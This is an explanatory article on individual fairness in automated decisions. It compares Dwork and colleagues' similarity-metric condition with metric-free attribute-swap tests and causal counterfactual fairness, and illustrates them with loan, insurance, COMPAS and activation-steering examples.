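# Metric-free individual fairness: treating similar people similarly without a similarity metric

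## What individual fairness requires and why the similarity metric is missing

Individual fairness requires a system that makes decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a university place, to treat two people similarly whenever they are similar for the task at hand. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gave this principle the mathematical form that most later work uses. That form needs a similarity metric, a function that takes any two people and returns a number for how far apart they are for the purpose of the decision. For example, two loan applicants who are about equally likely to repay would have a distance close to zero. For most decisions nobody has such a function, so "metric-free" methods try to achieve individual fairness without one.

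### Groups and individuals

Most research on fair algorithms compares groups. Demographic parity, the simplest group standard, requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. In *Metric-Free Individual Fairness with Cooperative Contextual Bandits*, Hu and Rangwala (2020) give the example of a firm that must hire 60% of its female applicants if it hires 60% of its male applicants. Anyone with the decision records can check this by counting. In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) attribute the practical appeal of group standards to this ease of checking, which requires no judgement about which individuals are similar.

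Equal rates across groups can hide bad treatment of individuals. Dwork and colleagues describe firms that interview enough minority candidates to make their interview rates look fine, but take less care to invite the strongest ones. A malicious firm might deliberately pick unqualified candidates to build a record that seems to justify rejecting the group later. An advertiser can similarly show an advertisement to equal shares of two groups while choosing likely buyers from one and people with no interest from the other. Ilvento (2019) points out in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* that a group standard offers a badly treated person only the assurance that the system also treats someone in another group badly, or treats someone in their own group well.

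### The condition and its two distances

Dwork and colleagues start from a decision rule M that may use chance. For each person x the rule gives a probability for every outcome, so M(x) might be "approve with probability 0.9, refuse with probability 0.1". The rule is individually fair if, for every pair of people x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Individual fairness compares two distances. The output divergence D measures how far apart two probability distributions over outcomes are, and anyone who can see the system's probabilities can compute it. The similarity metric d measures how far apart two people are. It has to come from outside the system because it expresses which differences between people should count in the decision, and how much.

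Suppose a bank's system approves applicant x with probability 0.9 and applicant y with probability 0.7, and the metric puts them 0.05 apart. For a yes/no outcome, the simplest choice of D is the difference between the two approval probabilities, here 0.2. This exceeds the metric distance by 0.15, so the rule violates the condition. The bank could repair it by moving each probability half of that excess towards the other, to 0.825 and 0.775. A formula in *Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026) implies that any repair must change at least one of the probabilities by at least 0.075, as this one does.

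The bank could also satisfy the condition by approving both with probability 0.1, because the condition concerns only how people are treated relative to one another. Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2020), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, illustrate this with a remark attributed to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser after the Columbia campus protests of the 1960s. He reportedly said that the police had treated him unjustly, because they hit him without provocation, but not unfairly, because they were doing the same to everyone else. A constant predictor, which gives everyone the same output, satisfies the condition under every possible d. Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, call this the trivial solution; the hard part is to be both fair and accurate. Dwork and colleagues therefore seek the rule with the smallest expected loss to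 the decision-maker among all those that meet the condition. Given d and a finite list of people, a linear program finds this rule efficiently.

The decision rule has to be randomized. With a hard cut-off at a credit score of 650, applicants at 649 and 650 have approval probabilities of 0 and 1. This is the largest possible gap, though hardly any sensible metric would put the two applicants far apart. To satisfy the fairness condition, the probability of approval has to rise gradually with credit score.

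Individual fairness does not guarantee demographic parity, and Dwork and colleagues worked out how much approval rates can differ between two groups under an individually fair rule. If D is the difference in approval probabilities and no two people are more than 1 apart under d, the largest possible gap equals the "earthmover distance" between the groups. This is the average distance d between matched people when the members of one group are matched with the members of the other to make that average as small as possible. So if d depends only on credit history and the two groups have the same mix of credit histories, their approval rates must be equal. If one group has worse histories overall, individual fairness permits a gap. Whether that gap is unjust depends on whether d should have counted credit history at all, or as heavily as it did.

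### Choosing the output divergence

Several formulas can serve as D. Write p and q for the approval probabilities of two people.

Total variation is half the sum, over all outcomes, of the absolute differences in probability. For a yes/no outcome it reduces to |p − q|, the difference used above.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q is p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). It is the average, under the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities that the two distributions give each outcome. Swapping p and q can change it, and it is infinite if the second distribution gives probability zero to an outcome that has positive probability under the first.

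The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems. It takes the midpoint r = (p + q)/2, computes the KL divergence from p to r and from q to r, and averages the two. The result is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69.

Dwork and colleagues also consider the largest log-ratio across outcomes, where an outcome's log-ratio is the logarithm of the ratio of the larger probability to the smaller. The table gives all of these measures, using natural logarithms, for the pair from the example and for a second pair with the same plain difference.

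| Output divergence | 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| KL, first to second | 0.116 | 0.081 |
| KL, second to first | 0.154 | 0.081 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.032 | 0.020 |
| Largest log-ratio | 1.099 | 0.405 |

Every measure except total variation is higher for the first pair. The largest log-ratio is high for that pair because the second applicant is three times as likely to be refused (0.3 against 0.1), and the plain difference does not reflect that ratio.

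With d = 0.05, the applicants at 0.9 and 0.7 fail the condition under total variation and pass it under Jensen-Shannon, so a value of d is meaningful only once D is fixed. Dwork and colleagues make a related point about scale. With total variation, the metric has to run from near 0 for similar people to near 1 for very dissimilar ones, whereas with the largest log-ratio, a very dissimilar pair can have a distance far above 1. Hu and Rangwala write that the output divergence is easy to define and that the choice among divergences has no effect on fairness. The second claim is true only if the aim is exactly equal outputs, since all these measures are zero exactly when the two distributions are identical. At any fixed positive tolerance, the choice can change which pairs pass, as the table shows. Still, choosing D is a technical choice among a few known formulas, and specifying d is much harder.

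### Who should supply the metric

Dwork and colleagues called justifying the availability of the metric "one of the most challenging aspects" of their framework. Ideally, the metric d would capture who is truly similar to whom. Failing that, it would be the best approximation society can agree on, and it would be public and open to continual refinement. They expected that a regulator would typically impose the metric or a civil rights organisation would propose it. They also pointed to rough metrics already in use, such as credit scores in lending and combinations of grades and test scores in college admissions. Their most promising example was AALIM, a cardiology project that uses heart sounds, scans and physicians' reports to find past patients similar to a new one, but they conceded that it did not yet provide the distances they needed.

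They also sketched how to build a metric. Machine learning could supply distances between two people from the same group, but comparisons across groups may need human insight and domain knowledge. An expert panel could state the correct distance for selected pairs. Because experts are costly, the open question was how few pairs the panel would need to judge.

It matters that someone other than the decision-maker supplies d, because every model is individually fair under some metric. Yeom and Fredrikson (2020) prove this in *Individual Fairness Revisited* by defining the distance between two people as the divergence between the model's own outputs for them. A bank that could choose d could remove the violation by setting the distance between the two applicants to 0.2. Yeom and Fredrikson use this result to look for the tightest metric of a simple, readable form under which a given model is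 fair, so that people can argue about whether that metric is reasonable. For a linear model, it is a weighted sum of the differences between two people's features, with the sizes of the model's coefficients as the weights, so a large weight on postcode would be visible. People would still have to judge whether that weight is too large, because the mathematics doesn't settle it.

### Why nobody has one

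Little has changed in fifteen years. Ilvento calls the need to construct a metric for each task the most significant barrier to individual fairness in practice. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, write that this bottleneck has prevented widespread adoption even in personalised medicine, where group standards fit badly. They add that the metric cannot be learned from observed data alone, because the problem is ill-posed without further context. Records show how people differ and what happened to them, but not which differences should count.

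In the meantime, researchers often use a simple substitute for the missing metric. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) notes that choosing a metric depends on context and often requires domain knowledge or expert input. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) also mentions deep domain knowledge, but then uses Euclidean distance between people's recorded features "for simplicity". Euclidean distance depends on the units of the columns, so recording income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars makes it outweigh every other feature. Rescaling the columns fixes this but amounts to deciding that all features matter equally.

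*An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2019) provides some evidence that Euclidean distance is a crude stand-in for a similarity metric. The study used records from COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending, to test whether defendants with closer risk scores were also closer in Euclidean distance. In the broadest test, the two measures disagreed in about 40% of comparisons, while random guessing would give 50%. COMPAS scores are not themselves a standard of fairness, so this shows only that Euclidean distance tracks one task-relevant ordering poorly.

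Writing d down is hard even for people who know the domain. For hiring, the survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) suggests comparing applicants by education level and job experience. An expert would then have to say how many years of experience offset a missing degree, whether the tenth year counts as much as the second, and whether the answer is the same for a nurse and a programmer. Setting a distance for each pair of applicants is no easier than writing a formula, since a thousand applicants make 499,500 pairs. Ilvento treats fairness as something "one can identify but not necessarily describe", and doubts that most people can produce a consistent set of numerical distances, since they never have to do it in ordinary life. Jung and colleagues give an example from tennis. After an umpire penalised Serena Williams in the 2018 US Open final, the player James Blake wrote that he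 had said worse and not been penalised. Blake immediately recognised that two people had been treated unequally, though nobody would expect him to define the distance function behind that judgment.

Even if experts could state their similarity metrics, they would not all state the same one. Jung and colleagues collected fairness judgments about COMPAS defendants from 43 people and found that their views of what was fair varied widely. Shah measured the disagreement more directly by having ten annotators judge whether the defendants in each of 500 pairs were similar, then doing the same with another 500 pairs for a second population. Agreement on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is unanimity, was 0.55 for the first population and 0.51 for the second. This agreement is moderate, so a metric fitted to the majority's answers would overrule many individual ones.

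The annotators in that study only had to say who is similar. Shah asked thirty Black and thirty White respondents how large a gap in risk scores is acceptable between similar defendants. Agreement within the two panels was lower on this question, at 0.40 and 0.43. By one summary, the middle half of the Black respondents set the largest acceptable gap, or cut-off, between 0.02 and 0.10, and the middle half of the White respondents set it between 0.035 and 0.178. The typical cut-off was somewhat higher in the White panel, but the uncertainty interval for the difference includes zero. Respondents therefore disagreed widely within each panel, but the study does not establish whether the two populations differ.

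Differences in leniency, rather than disagreement about which defendants are alike, may explain the apparently sharper split in the survey by Wang and colleagues. Twenty people who said they had served on juries assessed 200 defendants. One respondent would have granted bail to 76.5% of the defendants they had rated extremely likely to reoffend, and at least one other would have granted it to none of theirs. Two people can agree entirely on which defendants are alike and still differ on how lenient to be with all of them, and the condition of Dwork and colleagues does not specify a level of leniency.

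### When judgments of similarity do not form a metric

A metric must satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance from A to C is at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C, but human judgments of similarity may violate this rule. *Features of Similarity* (Tversky, 1977) gives the classic example: Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are near each other, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of their politics at the time, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. Loan applicants could form the same pattern if A resembles B in income and B resembles C in repayment history, but A and C have nothing in common.

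Tversky noted that such examples do not necessarily refute the triangle inequality. If people only rank pairs as more or less similar, one can add a large constant to every distance, which keeps the ranking and makes the inequality true. Testing the inequality therefore requires an extra assumption. In *Similarity, separability, and the triangle inequality*, Tversky and Gati assumed that distances along a single dimension add up. According to *Good Recognition is Non-Metric* (2013), a computer vision paper, people's judgments then violated the inequality to a statistically significant degree. In *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments* (2017), Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues assumed instead that similarity falls off exponentially with distance, which turns the inequality into a rule about products. For example, on a scale from 0 to 1, if A and B have similarity 0.8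 and so do B and C, then A and C must have at least 0.64. They had 431 people rate pairs of countries or everyday objects online, and report that people can violate the rule. Each result depends on its added assumption, and neither concerns applicants or defendants, but they make it risky to assume that an expert's sense of similarity is a metric.

Violating the triangle inequality would matter very little for the definition itself. Dwork and colleagues note that the distance d only has to be non-negative, symmetric, and zero between a person and themselves, although their theorem on approval gaps between groups does use the triangle inequality. Even people's similarity judgments may not be symmetric, since Tversky found that people judge North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea, but a designer can make d symmetric by using the smaller of the two distances.

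A metric that breaks the triangle inequality leaves the fairness condition coherent but makes it stricter than the expert intended. Suppose an expert puts A and B 0.05 apart, B and C 0.05 apart, and A and C 0.6 apart, and approval probabilities may differ by no more than these distances. Differences in probability obey the triangle inequality, so A's and C's can differ by at most 0.10, even though the expert allowed 0.6. Shah's analysis shows that, in general, the effective limit for two people is the length of the shortest path between them through all the other pairs. Breaking the triangle inequality causes a different problem for methods that use the distances people have given to infer the ones they weren't asked about. Ilvento's method relies on the triangle inequality to do this and loses its guarantee if the inequality fails.

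### Two meanings of "metric-free"

Hu and Rangwala use "metric-free individual fairness" for a method that involves no human judgment of similarity. It compares one person's predicted outcomes under two values of a sensitive attribute, a characteristic such as sex or race that should not by itself change the decision. The only measure left is the output divergence D. They present this as an advantage over methods that consult people, whose judgments they describe as prone to error and hard to implement.

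Bechavod, Jung and Wu (2022), in *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning*, use human judgment without giving the learning method any numerical distances. They assume that some distance function d exists, but don't require it to satisfy the triangle inequality or follow a particular formula. They also assume that an auditor can look at a set of decisions and identify a pair of people whom the system should have treated more alike.

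The two applicants at 0.9 and 0.7 show how much these meanings differ. If the applicants differ only slightly, in their job histories, and each would get the same probability under any other sex or race, Hu and Rangwala's method would find no unfairness, because it never compares one applicant with the other. But an auditor could report the pair immediately, even without being able to say that the right distance was 0.05.

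## Comparing a person's outcomes under two values of a sensitive attribute

Hu and Rangwala compare each person only with a copy of that person. They describe someone by a list of features x and a sensitive attribute S that takes the value 0 or 1, such as male or female. The system gives the person a probability for every outcome, written P(Y | x, S = s). Their definition of metric-free individual fairness requires, for every person with features x and attribute s, that

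D(P(Y | x, S = s), P(Y | x, S = 1 − s)) < ε,

where D is the output divergence and ε is a small positive number. For example, suppose a bank approves a woman's loan with probability 0.7, and would approve the same application with probability 0.9 if it listed her as a man. Under total variation the gap is 0.2, so the bank fails the test for any ε up to 0.2.

The main argument for this definition is that it is hard to justify a similarity metric for each new task. An output divergence is a standard formula that works equally well for loans and parole. Anyone who can query the system can submit an application twice, changing the sensitive attribute S the second time, and compute the divergence D from the two answers.

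### The metric hidden in the choice of pairs

Dwork and colleagues require D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people, so someone has to supply a distance d(x, y) for each pair. Hu and Rangwala avoid this by comparing each person's record only with a copy in which the sensitive attribute is swapped. For a thousand applicants, this reduces the number of comparisons from 499,500 to a thousand. Since the two records in every comparison differ only in that attribute, one constant ε can replace the function d.

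That constant ε is still a distance, and the new definition is a special case of the old one. We can treat each record (x, s) as a person and set the distance d between two records to ε if they differ only in S, and to the largest value D can take if they differ in anything else. Under total variation the largest value is 1, so the condition always holds for records that differ in anything besides S. KL divergence and the largest log-ratio have no upper limit, so with those the distance between such records has to be infinite. For records that differ only in S, the condition becomes D ≤ ε, which is Hu and Rangwala's requirement except that theirs uses a strict inequality. This d also satisfies the triangle inequality.

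The definition is metric-free only in that nobody has to write a metric down. The implied metric puts two applicants whose incomes differ by one dollar as far apart as any two people can be, and treats two records that differ only in sex as almost the same person. The choice of pairs determines who counts as similar, as a metric otherwise would, and D only measures the result. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) makes a similar observation about a loan applicant whose recorded gender changes from male to female: if one ignores the connections between gender and the applicant's other features, asking what would have happened to a woman becomes indistinguishable from individual fairness.

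This metric is defensible because most people would accept that sex alone should not change a loan decision. They would agree on that much more easily than on whether two particular applicants are 0.05 or 0.10 apart. But the metric leaves every other comparison between people unchecked.

### Rules that pass

Suppose a bank approves applicants with probability 0.9 if their income in dollars is an even number and 0.1 if it is odd. Two women with identical histories, one earning $40,000 and the other $40,001, have approval probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. No applicant's probability would change if the bank recorded a different sex, so the rule has a divergence of zero for everyone. The hard cut-off at a credit score of 650 also passes this test, though it fails the condition of Dwork and colleagues. Hu and Rangwala require that one attribute have no direct influence on the decision. This is reasonable,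 but it differs from the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment.

Swapping the sensitive attribute detects some abuses that demographic parity misses, such as a firm interviewing its strongest male applicants and its weakest female ones at equal rates. If the firm's rule uses recorded sex, the swap shows that a strong female applicant would get an interview if she were listed as a man. The swap doesn't detect the problem if the firm picks badly from both groups in the same way.

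The comparison also reveals nothing if the firm uses a substitute for sex. If a system never receives S as an input, its two outputs are identical for every x, and D is zero for any choice of divergence. Conversely, if the outputs are identical for every x, a rule that uses x alone could produce the same decisions. Hu and Rangwala want ε to be arbitrarily small. In that limit, their definition amounts to "fairness through unawareness", the requirement that a system not use the sensitive attribute, which a bank can meet by deleting a column. The definition allows a system to use S a little only when ε is larger.

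Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) point out in *Counterfactual Fairness* that unawareness, or deleting the sensitive attribute, is weak because the remaining features can carry the same information. Kilbertus (2021) gives the example of names in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*. A name is not usually a protected attribute, but an algorithm can infer a person's gender from it and then exploit any correlations with gender in the training data. He also mentions Amazon's free same-day delivery, which at its launch left out predominantly Black ZIP codes in some cities. A rule that uses only ZIP codes would give each resident of an excluded area the same result regardless of the race on their record.

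Dwork and colleagues proposed a metric with this problem in mind. They call such substitutes "redundant encodings" of group membership, and they wanted to rule out practices such as redlining, in which a lender refuses whole neighbourhoods. If the metric d depends on creditworthiness and not on address, two equally creditworthy people in different neighbourhoods are close together, so a lender can't treat them very differently. The metric implied by the attribute swap puts those two people at the maximum distance, so giving up d removes much of the protection against proxies.

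Unawareness does have some legal significance. Kilbertus notes that people often credit it with avoiding "disparate treatment", the American term for decisions that explicitly depend on a protected attribute and for intentional discrimination. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2020 US Supreme Court decision on sex discrimination in employment, in which the court said its test was to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". An attribute swap is a very literal implementation of that test.

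*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tries to deal with proxies without building a full similarity metric. It neutralises the features that stand in for protected attributes and checks whether a particular hiring decision changes. This needs only query access to the scoring system. Someone still has to decide which features are proxies, and that is not obvious for a feature like an employment gap, which may reflect both childcare and lost skills.

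*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026), which studies credit decisions, raises a different objection to the swap. Changing an applicant's race but keeping the ZIP code may produce a combination that is rare or absent in the real population, and how a model treats such a record may reveal little about how it treats actual people. The paper instead matches each applicant with a real applicant from the other group who has similar finances. This requires a list of the financial features that should determine creditworthiness and a way to decide which applicant is nearest. Together, these amount to a similarity metric, though a less ambitious one than Dwork and colleagues asked for.

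### Does the choice of divergence matter?

For the attribute swap, the choice of divergence can affect fairness, contrary to Hu and Rangwala's claim, because their definition has a positive tolerance. The effect is clearest when approval is rare. The table compares three pairs of approval probabilities, each for one applicant under the two values of S.

| Approval probabilities | Total variation | KL, first to second | KL, second to first | Largest log-ratio |
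|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.0141 | 0.0067 | 2.303 |
| 0.509 and 0.500 | 0.009 | 0.00016 | 0.00016 | 0.018 |
| 0.55 and 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.105 |

Total variation is the same whether changing S moves the probability of approval from 0.01 to 0.001 or from 0.509 to 0.500. Among 10,000 applicants, either change lowers the expected number of approvals by 90, from 100 to 10 or from 5,090 to 5,000. But in the first case, approval is ten times as likely under one value of S as under the other, and the KL divergence is about 87 times as large as in the second. With a tolerance of 0.001 on the KL divergence, the first case fails and the second passes.

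Choosing a suitable tolerance for each formula does not fix this either, because the formulas rank gaps differently. The gap between 0.55 and 0.50 is more than five times as large as the gap between 0.01 and 0.001 under total variation, but under KL divergence the second gap is nearly three times as large as the first. A total variation limit of 0.02 would reject the first gap and accept the second, which no limit on KL divergence can do.

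The direction of the KL divergence matters here too. Hu and Rangwala measure it from the output for a person's actual attribute to the output for the swapped one. Suppose a man has a 0.01 chance of a scholarship and would have a 0.001 chance as a woman. His divergence is 0.0141. A woman with the same features has a 0.001 chance and would have a 0.01 chance as a man, so her divergence is 0.0067. At a tolerance of 0.01, his case violates the test and hers does not, although she is the one at a disadvantage. If the data included her but nobody like him, the system would pass. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.0021 for both.

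Whether ratios or differences matter more depends on what is at stake. For a rare benefit such as a scholarship, a tenfold ratio seems serious even though few people gain or lose by it. For a routine approval, the difference seems the better guide because it reflects how many people are affected. Choosing D therefore involves a judgment about fairness, and it can also determine whether an auditor notices an effect. *Compared to What?* (2026) reports that, in tests that change one factor in a language model's prompt, measures computed on each sample's output distribution, such as KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence, detect effects far more readily than the rate at which final answers flip.

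### Changing what the attribute causes

Like Hu and Rangwala, Kusner and colleagues ask what would have happened to a person if their sex or race had been different. But in Kusner and colleagues' approach, anything else about the person that might have been different as a result should change along with the sensitive attribute S.

To work out which, they need a causal model. It consists of observed variables, unobserved background factors U that none of the observed variables cause, and an equation for each observed variable in terms of its causes. A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x and attribute s, every outcome y and every alternative value s′,

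Counterfactual fairness requires that a person with features x and sensitive attribute s have the same probability of receiving prediction y whether the attribute is set to s or to a different value s′: P(Ŷ with S set to s = y | X = x, S = s) = P(Ŷ with S set to s′ = y | X = x, S = s).

Both sides condition on the person's actual features and attribute. One infers the background factors U from what is known about the person, replaces the value of S, recomputes every feature that depends on S, and then computes the new prediction.

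Their example of the red car shows how much this can matter. An insurer wants to predict accident rates. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. People of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. In a simple version, let U be a driver's aggressiveness, let S be 1 for the race in question and 0 otherwise, let the car's redness be X = S + U, and let the accident rate equal U. A driver with S = 1 and U = 2 then has a car of redness 3.

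The insurer could ignore race and set its price to X, or it could set the price to X − S, which ordinary regression on both variables would give here. A plain swap changes S to 0 and leaves the car's redness unchanged. A causal swap keeps U at 2, sets S to 0 and recalculates the redness as 2.

| Pricing rule | Actual driver (S = 1, X = 3) | Plain swap (S = 0, X = 3) | Causal swap (S = 0, X = 2) |
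|---|---|---|---|
| Price = X | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Price = X − S | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The race-blind price passes the plain swap test but fails the causal one, and the reverse is true of the price that uses race. If the story about red cars is true, the causal test gives the right result. Under the race-blind rule, this driver pays an extra unit for a taste in cars that has nothing to do with accidents, and the other rule uses race only to subtract that unit.

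The plain swap goes wrong here because it compares the driver with a different person. In this model, someone with S = 0 and a car of redness 3 must have U = 3, so the swapped record describes a more aggressive person, who ought to pay more. Kusner and colleagues make the general point in their supplement that comparing units with different values of the attribute but the same X means comparing different individuals, which can show a difference even when the predictor is counterfactually fair.

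"Counterfactual Fairness" also tested its definition on data from 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, predicting first-year grades. The researchers assumed that race and sex affect entrance-exam scores and earlier grades. A regression on all the features, including race and sex, had a root-mean-square error of 0.873, and leaving out race and sex raised it to 0.894. Two counterfactually fair versions had errors 5 to 6 percent higher than the regression on all the features. One used only an inferred "knowledge" variable (0.929), and the other used the parts of students' scores that race and sex did not predict (0.918). When the researchers simulated changing students' race, along with its assumed effects on their scores and grades, the predictions of both ordinary regressions changed, though less for the one that left out race and sex. These results depend on the assumed causal model,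 so they show how much counterfactual fairness would reduce accuracy if the model were right, but not whether the model describes law students correctly.

Sometimes the right comparison changes only the sensitive attribute. The standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, when the university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it disappeared within departments. Kusner and colleagues suggest holding department fixed when changing sex if one regards the choice of department as the applicant's own, and they give a version of their definition that allows this for chosen features.

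Holding every feature fixed in this way reduces the calculation to changing S and leaving x alone, which is the comparison Hu and Rangwala make. In causal terms, any influence of sex or race is acceptable under their definition if it passes through another recorded feature. That may be defensible for the choice of department, although Kilbertus has doubts even there, since a hostile atmosphere or a lack of role models may have kept women away from some departments. It is much harder to defend for ZIP codes in a segregated city.

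### What the causal model costs

Hu and Rangwala reject counterfactual fairness because it depends on "untestable assumptions about causal relationships between variables". The objection is reasonable, and Kusner and colleagues concede most of it. Infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, so a causal model's equations generally can't be falsified, even with experimental data on every variable. Kusner and colleagues recommend treating a causal model as a provisional conjecture.

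Weaker causal assumptions are possible, but they let a predictor use less information. The least demanding option is to predict only from features that the sensitive attribute does not cause, which requires knowing roughly the causal order of the variables. Many problems have few or no such features, and Kusner and colleagues found none they could use in the law school data. Postulating hidden variables such as "knowledge" recovers some information. A fully deterministic set of equations recovers the most but is the hardest to validate, as Hu and Rangwala note.

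A wrong causal model can do harm. Suppose the insurer believes that race affects car colour but it doesn't, so that X = U for everyone. The price X − S then undercharges every driver with S = 1 by one unit, which creates a racial difference that wouldn't exist if the insurer had ignored race. Kilbertus warns more generally that a classifier designed to be causally fair will be unfair in use if the real causal structure differs from the assumed one. He develops tools to calculate how unfair it could become for a given amount of unmeasured confounding, meaning hidden common causes.

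*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, 2025) uses observational data to compute bounds, rather than single values, for measures of counterfactual fairness. Rho applied the method to COMPAS and found a positive effect on the score from changing race to African-American, which Rho classifies as spurious rather than directly causal, and a negative direct effect from changing age from young to old. *FairPFN* (2025) uses a neural network to remove the causal effect of a protected attribute from predictions, without requiring the user to supply a causal model. It matched methods that had access to inferred causal information. The network learned from synthetic data sets drawn from many causal models, so its causal assumptions come from whoever designed those models.

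Hu and Rangwala say that their definition "requires no assumptions". An auditor can run the test without any, which is a real advantage when they have no causal model and no prospect of getting one, but interpreting a pass does require assumptions. The race-blind insurer passes, and whether this is good depends on why people of one race drive red cars. A failure is easier to interpret because it establishes that the recorded attribute changes the output, though the system may be using the attribute to correct for something, as with the price X − S.

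### Plain and propagated swaps compared

In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) tried both kinds of swap on the same model, TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data. They used two data sets, UTICalc, which covers the risk of urinary tract infection in 1,686 small children, and COMPAS, which has records of 6,172 defendants. The sensitive attribute in both was race, reduced to two categories.

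For the plain swap, the researchers changed only race. For the other kind, they gave each record to Llama 3, a small language model with 8 billion parameters, and asked what the record would have looked like if the person's race had been different. They instructed the model to change only features with a plausible causal path from race and to avoid stereotypes. They then discarded any answer that conflicted with a causal structure estimated from the data, which left 271 of 398 pairs for UTICalc and 2,853 of 3,696 for COMPAS.

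They used the pairs to correct the network as well as test it. For each kind of pair, they computed the difference between the network's internal activations on the original and altered records. They then added a multiple of this difference to the activations during prediction, to push the network's internal state away from the direction associated with race. They measured the effect of race as the average absolute change in predicted probability between a record and its counterpart, which for a yes/no outcome is total variation averaged over people. The table gives the results at the main steering strength. An asterisk marks changes whose 95% interval includes zero.

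| Correction learned from | Tested on | Change in effect of race | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTICalc, plain swap | UTICalc | −0.154 | −0.055 |
| UTICalc, plain swap | COMPAS | −0.089 | −0.043 |
| COMPAS, plain swap | UTICalc | −0.125 | −0.010* |
| COMPAS, plain swap | COMPAS | +0.165 | −0.025* |
| UTICalc, propagated swap | UTICalc | −0.021 | 0 |
| UTICalc, propagated swap | COMPAS | −0.018 | −0.020 |
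| COMPAS, propagated swap | UTICalc | −0.088 | 0 |
| COMPAS, propagated swap | COMPAS | −0.046 | −0.006* |

Plain swaps produced larger reductions in three of the four tests, but in the fourth, the correction learned from plain swaps on COMPAS increased the effect of race on that same dataset by 0.165. Anderson and colleagues suspect this happened because the swap left unchanged other features that correlate strongly with race. They also suggest that plain swaps create unrealistic records, so the correction partly removes the network's response to odd inputs, which would explain the greater loss of accuracy.

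These explanations are plausible, but the experiment can't confirm them, because the two methods differed in the number of pairs and the filtering as well as the kind of swap. The sizes of the reductions are also hard to compare, because swaps that change different sets of features measure different effects of race. And the propagated swaps are only as good as the causal relationships that a small language model has learned, checked against a causal structure that an algorithm estimated by assuming linear relationships and no hidden common causes. Anderson and colleagues say that passing this check is not evidence of exact causal effects. The increase on COMPAS is still a useful warning, because a correction built entirely from plain swaps made the problem worse on the data it came from.

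### Is there such a thing as the same person with a different race?

Both kinds of swap assume that a person whose sex or race is changed is still the same person. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this assumption misunderstands what race is. Her title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy wears white make-up to find out how New York treats a white man. Social scientists do something similar in audit studies, where they send employers matched applications that differ only in a detail that suggests the applicant's race. In the best known of these studies, described by Mossé and colleagues, applications with white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

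Kohler-Hausmann objects that the model of "otherwise identical" people who differ only in race reduces race to its signs, such as skin colour or a name. On the constructivist view she defends, racial categories are the product of slavery, segregation and other social practices, and the signs of race affect how people interpret everything else about a person. Two applications that match on paper may therefore differ in more than race, because the same school or job history means something different in each. Her objection does not depend on race being impossible to manipulate, a problem that audit studies avoid.

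Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, make a similar argument against causal models. (This is the philosopher Lily Hu, not the Qian Hu who wrote with Rangwala.) Causal models assume "modularity", which means that one can alter one causal mechanism and leave the others unchanged. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. They compare sex to being Catholic. If a model has an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass", modularity would allow one to switch all Catholics to Saturday services at a synagogue without changing what "Catholic" means or any of its other effects. But Mass is part of what makes Catholicism what it is. Similarly, they argue, the view of mathematics as a male subject is part of the social meaning of sex, so one can't hold the choice of department fixed, change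 sex, and treat the result as the effect of sex alone.

They add an argument about why discrimination is wrong. Imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but it isn't wrong in the way that sex discrimination is, since nothing else in society depends on earlobes. If sex were just a physical trait with no social consequences, it would be hard to say why a causal arrow from sex to admission was especially wrong.

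How much of this damages the attribute-swap comparison depends on what one claims it shows. The swap is well defined as an operation on software, since the system accepts a record with S = 0 or S = 1 and one can compute its output for both. The usual defence of audit studies is similar. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) report that the predominant view among causal researchers is that the effect of race is the effect of perceived race, and for a computer system the recorded value is the nearest thing to a perception. But a system can show no such effect and still treat people differently from how it would have if their race had been different. Hu and Rangwala move from the absence of this effect to the broader claim when they describe the swap as showing that a person's sensitive attribute does not influence the prediction.

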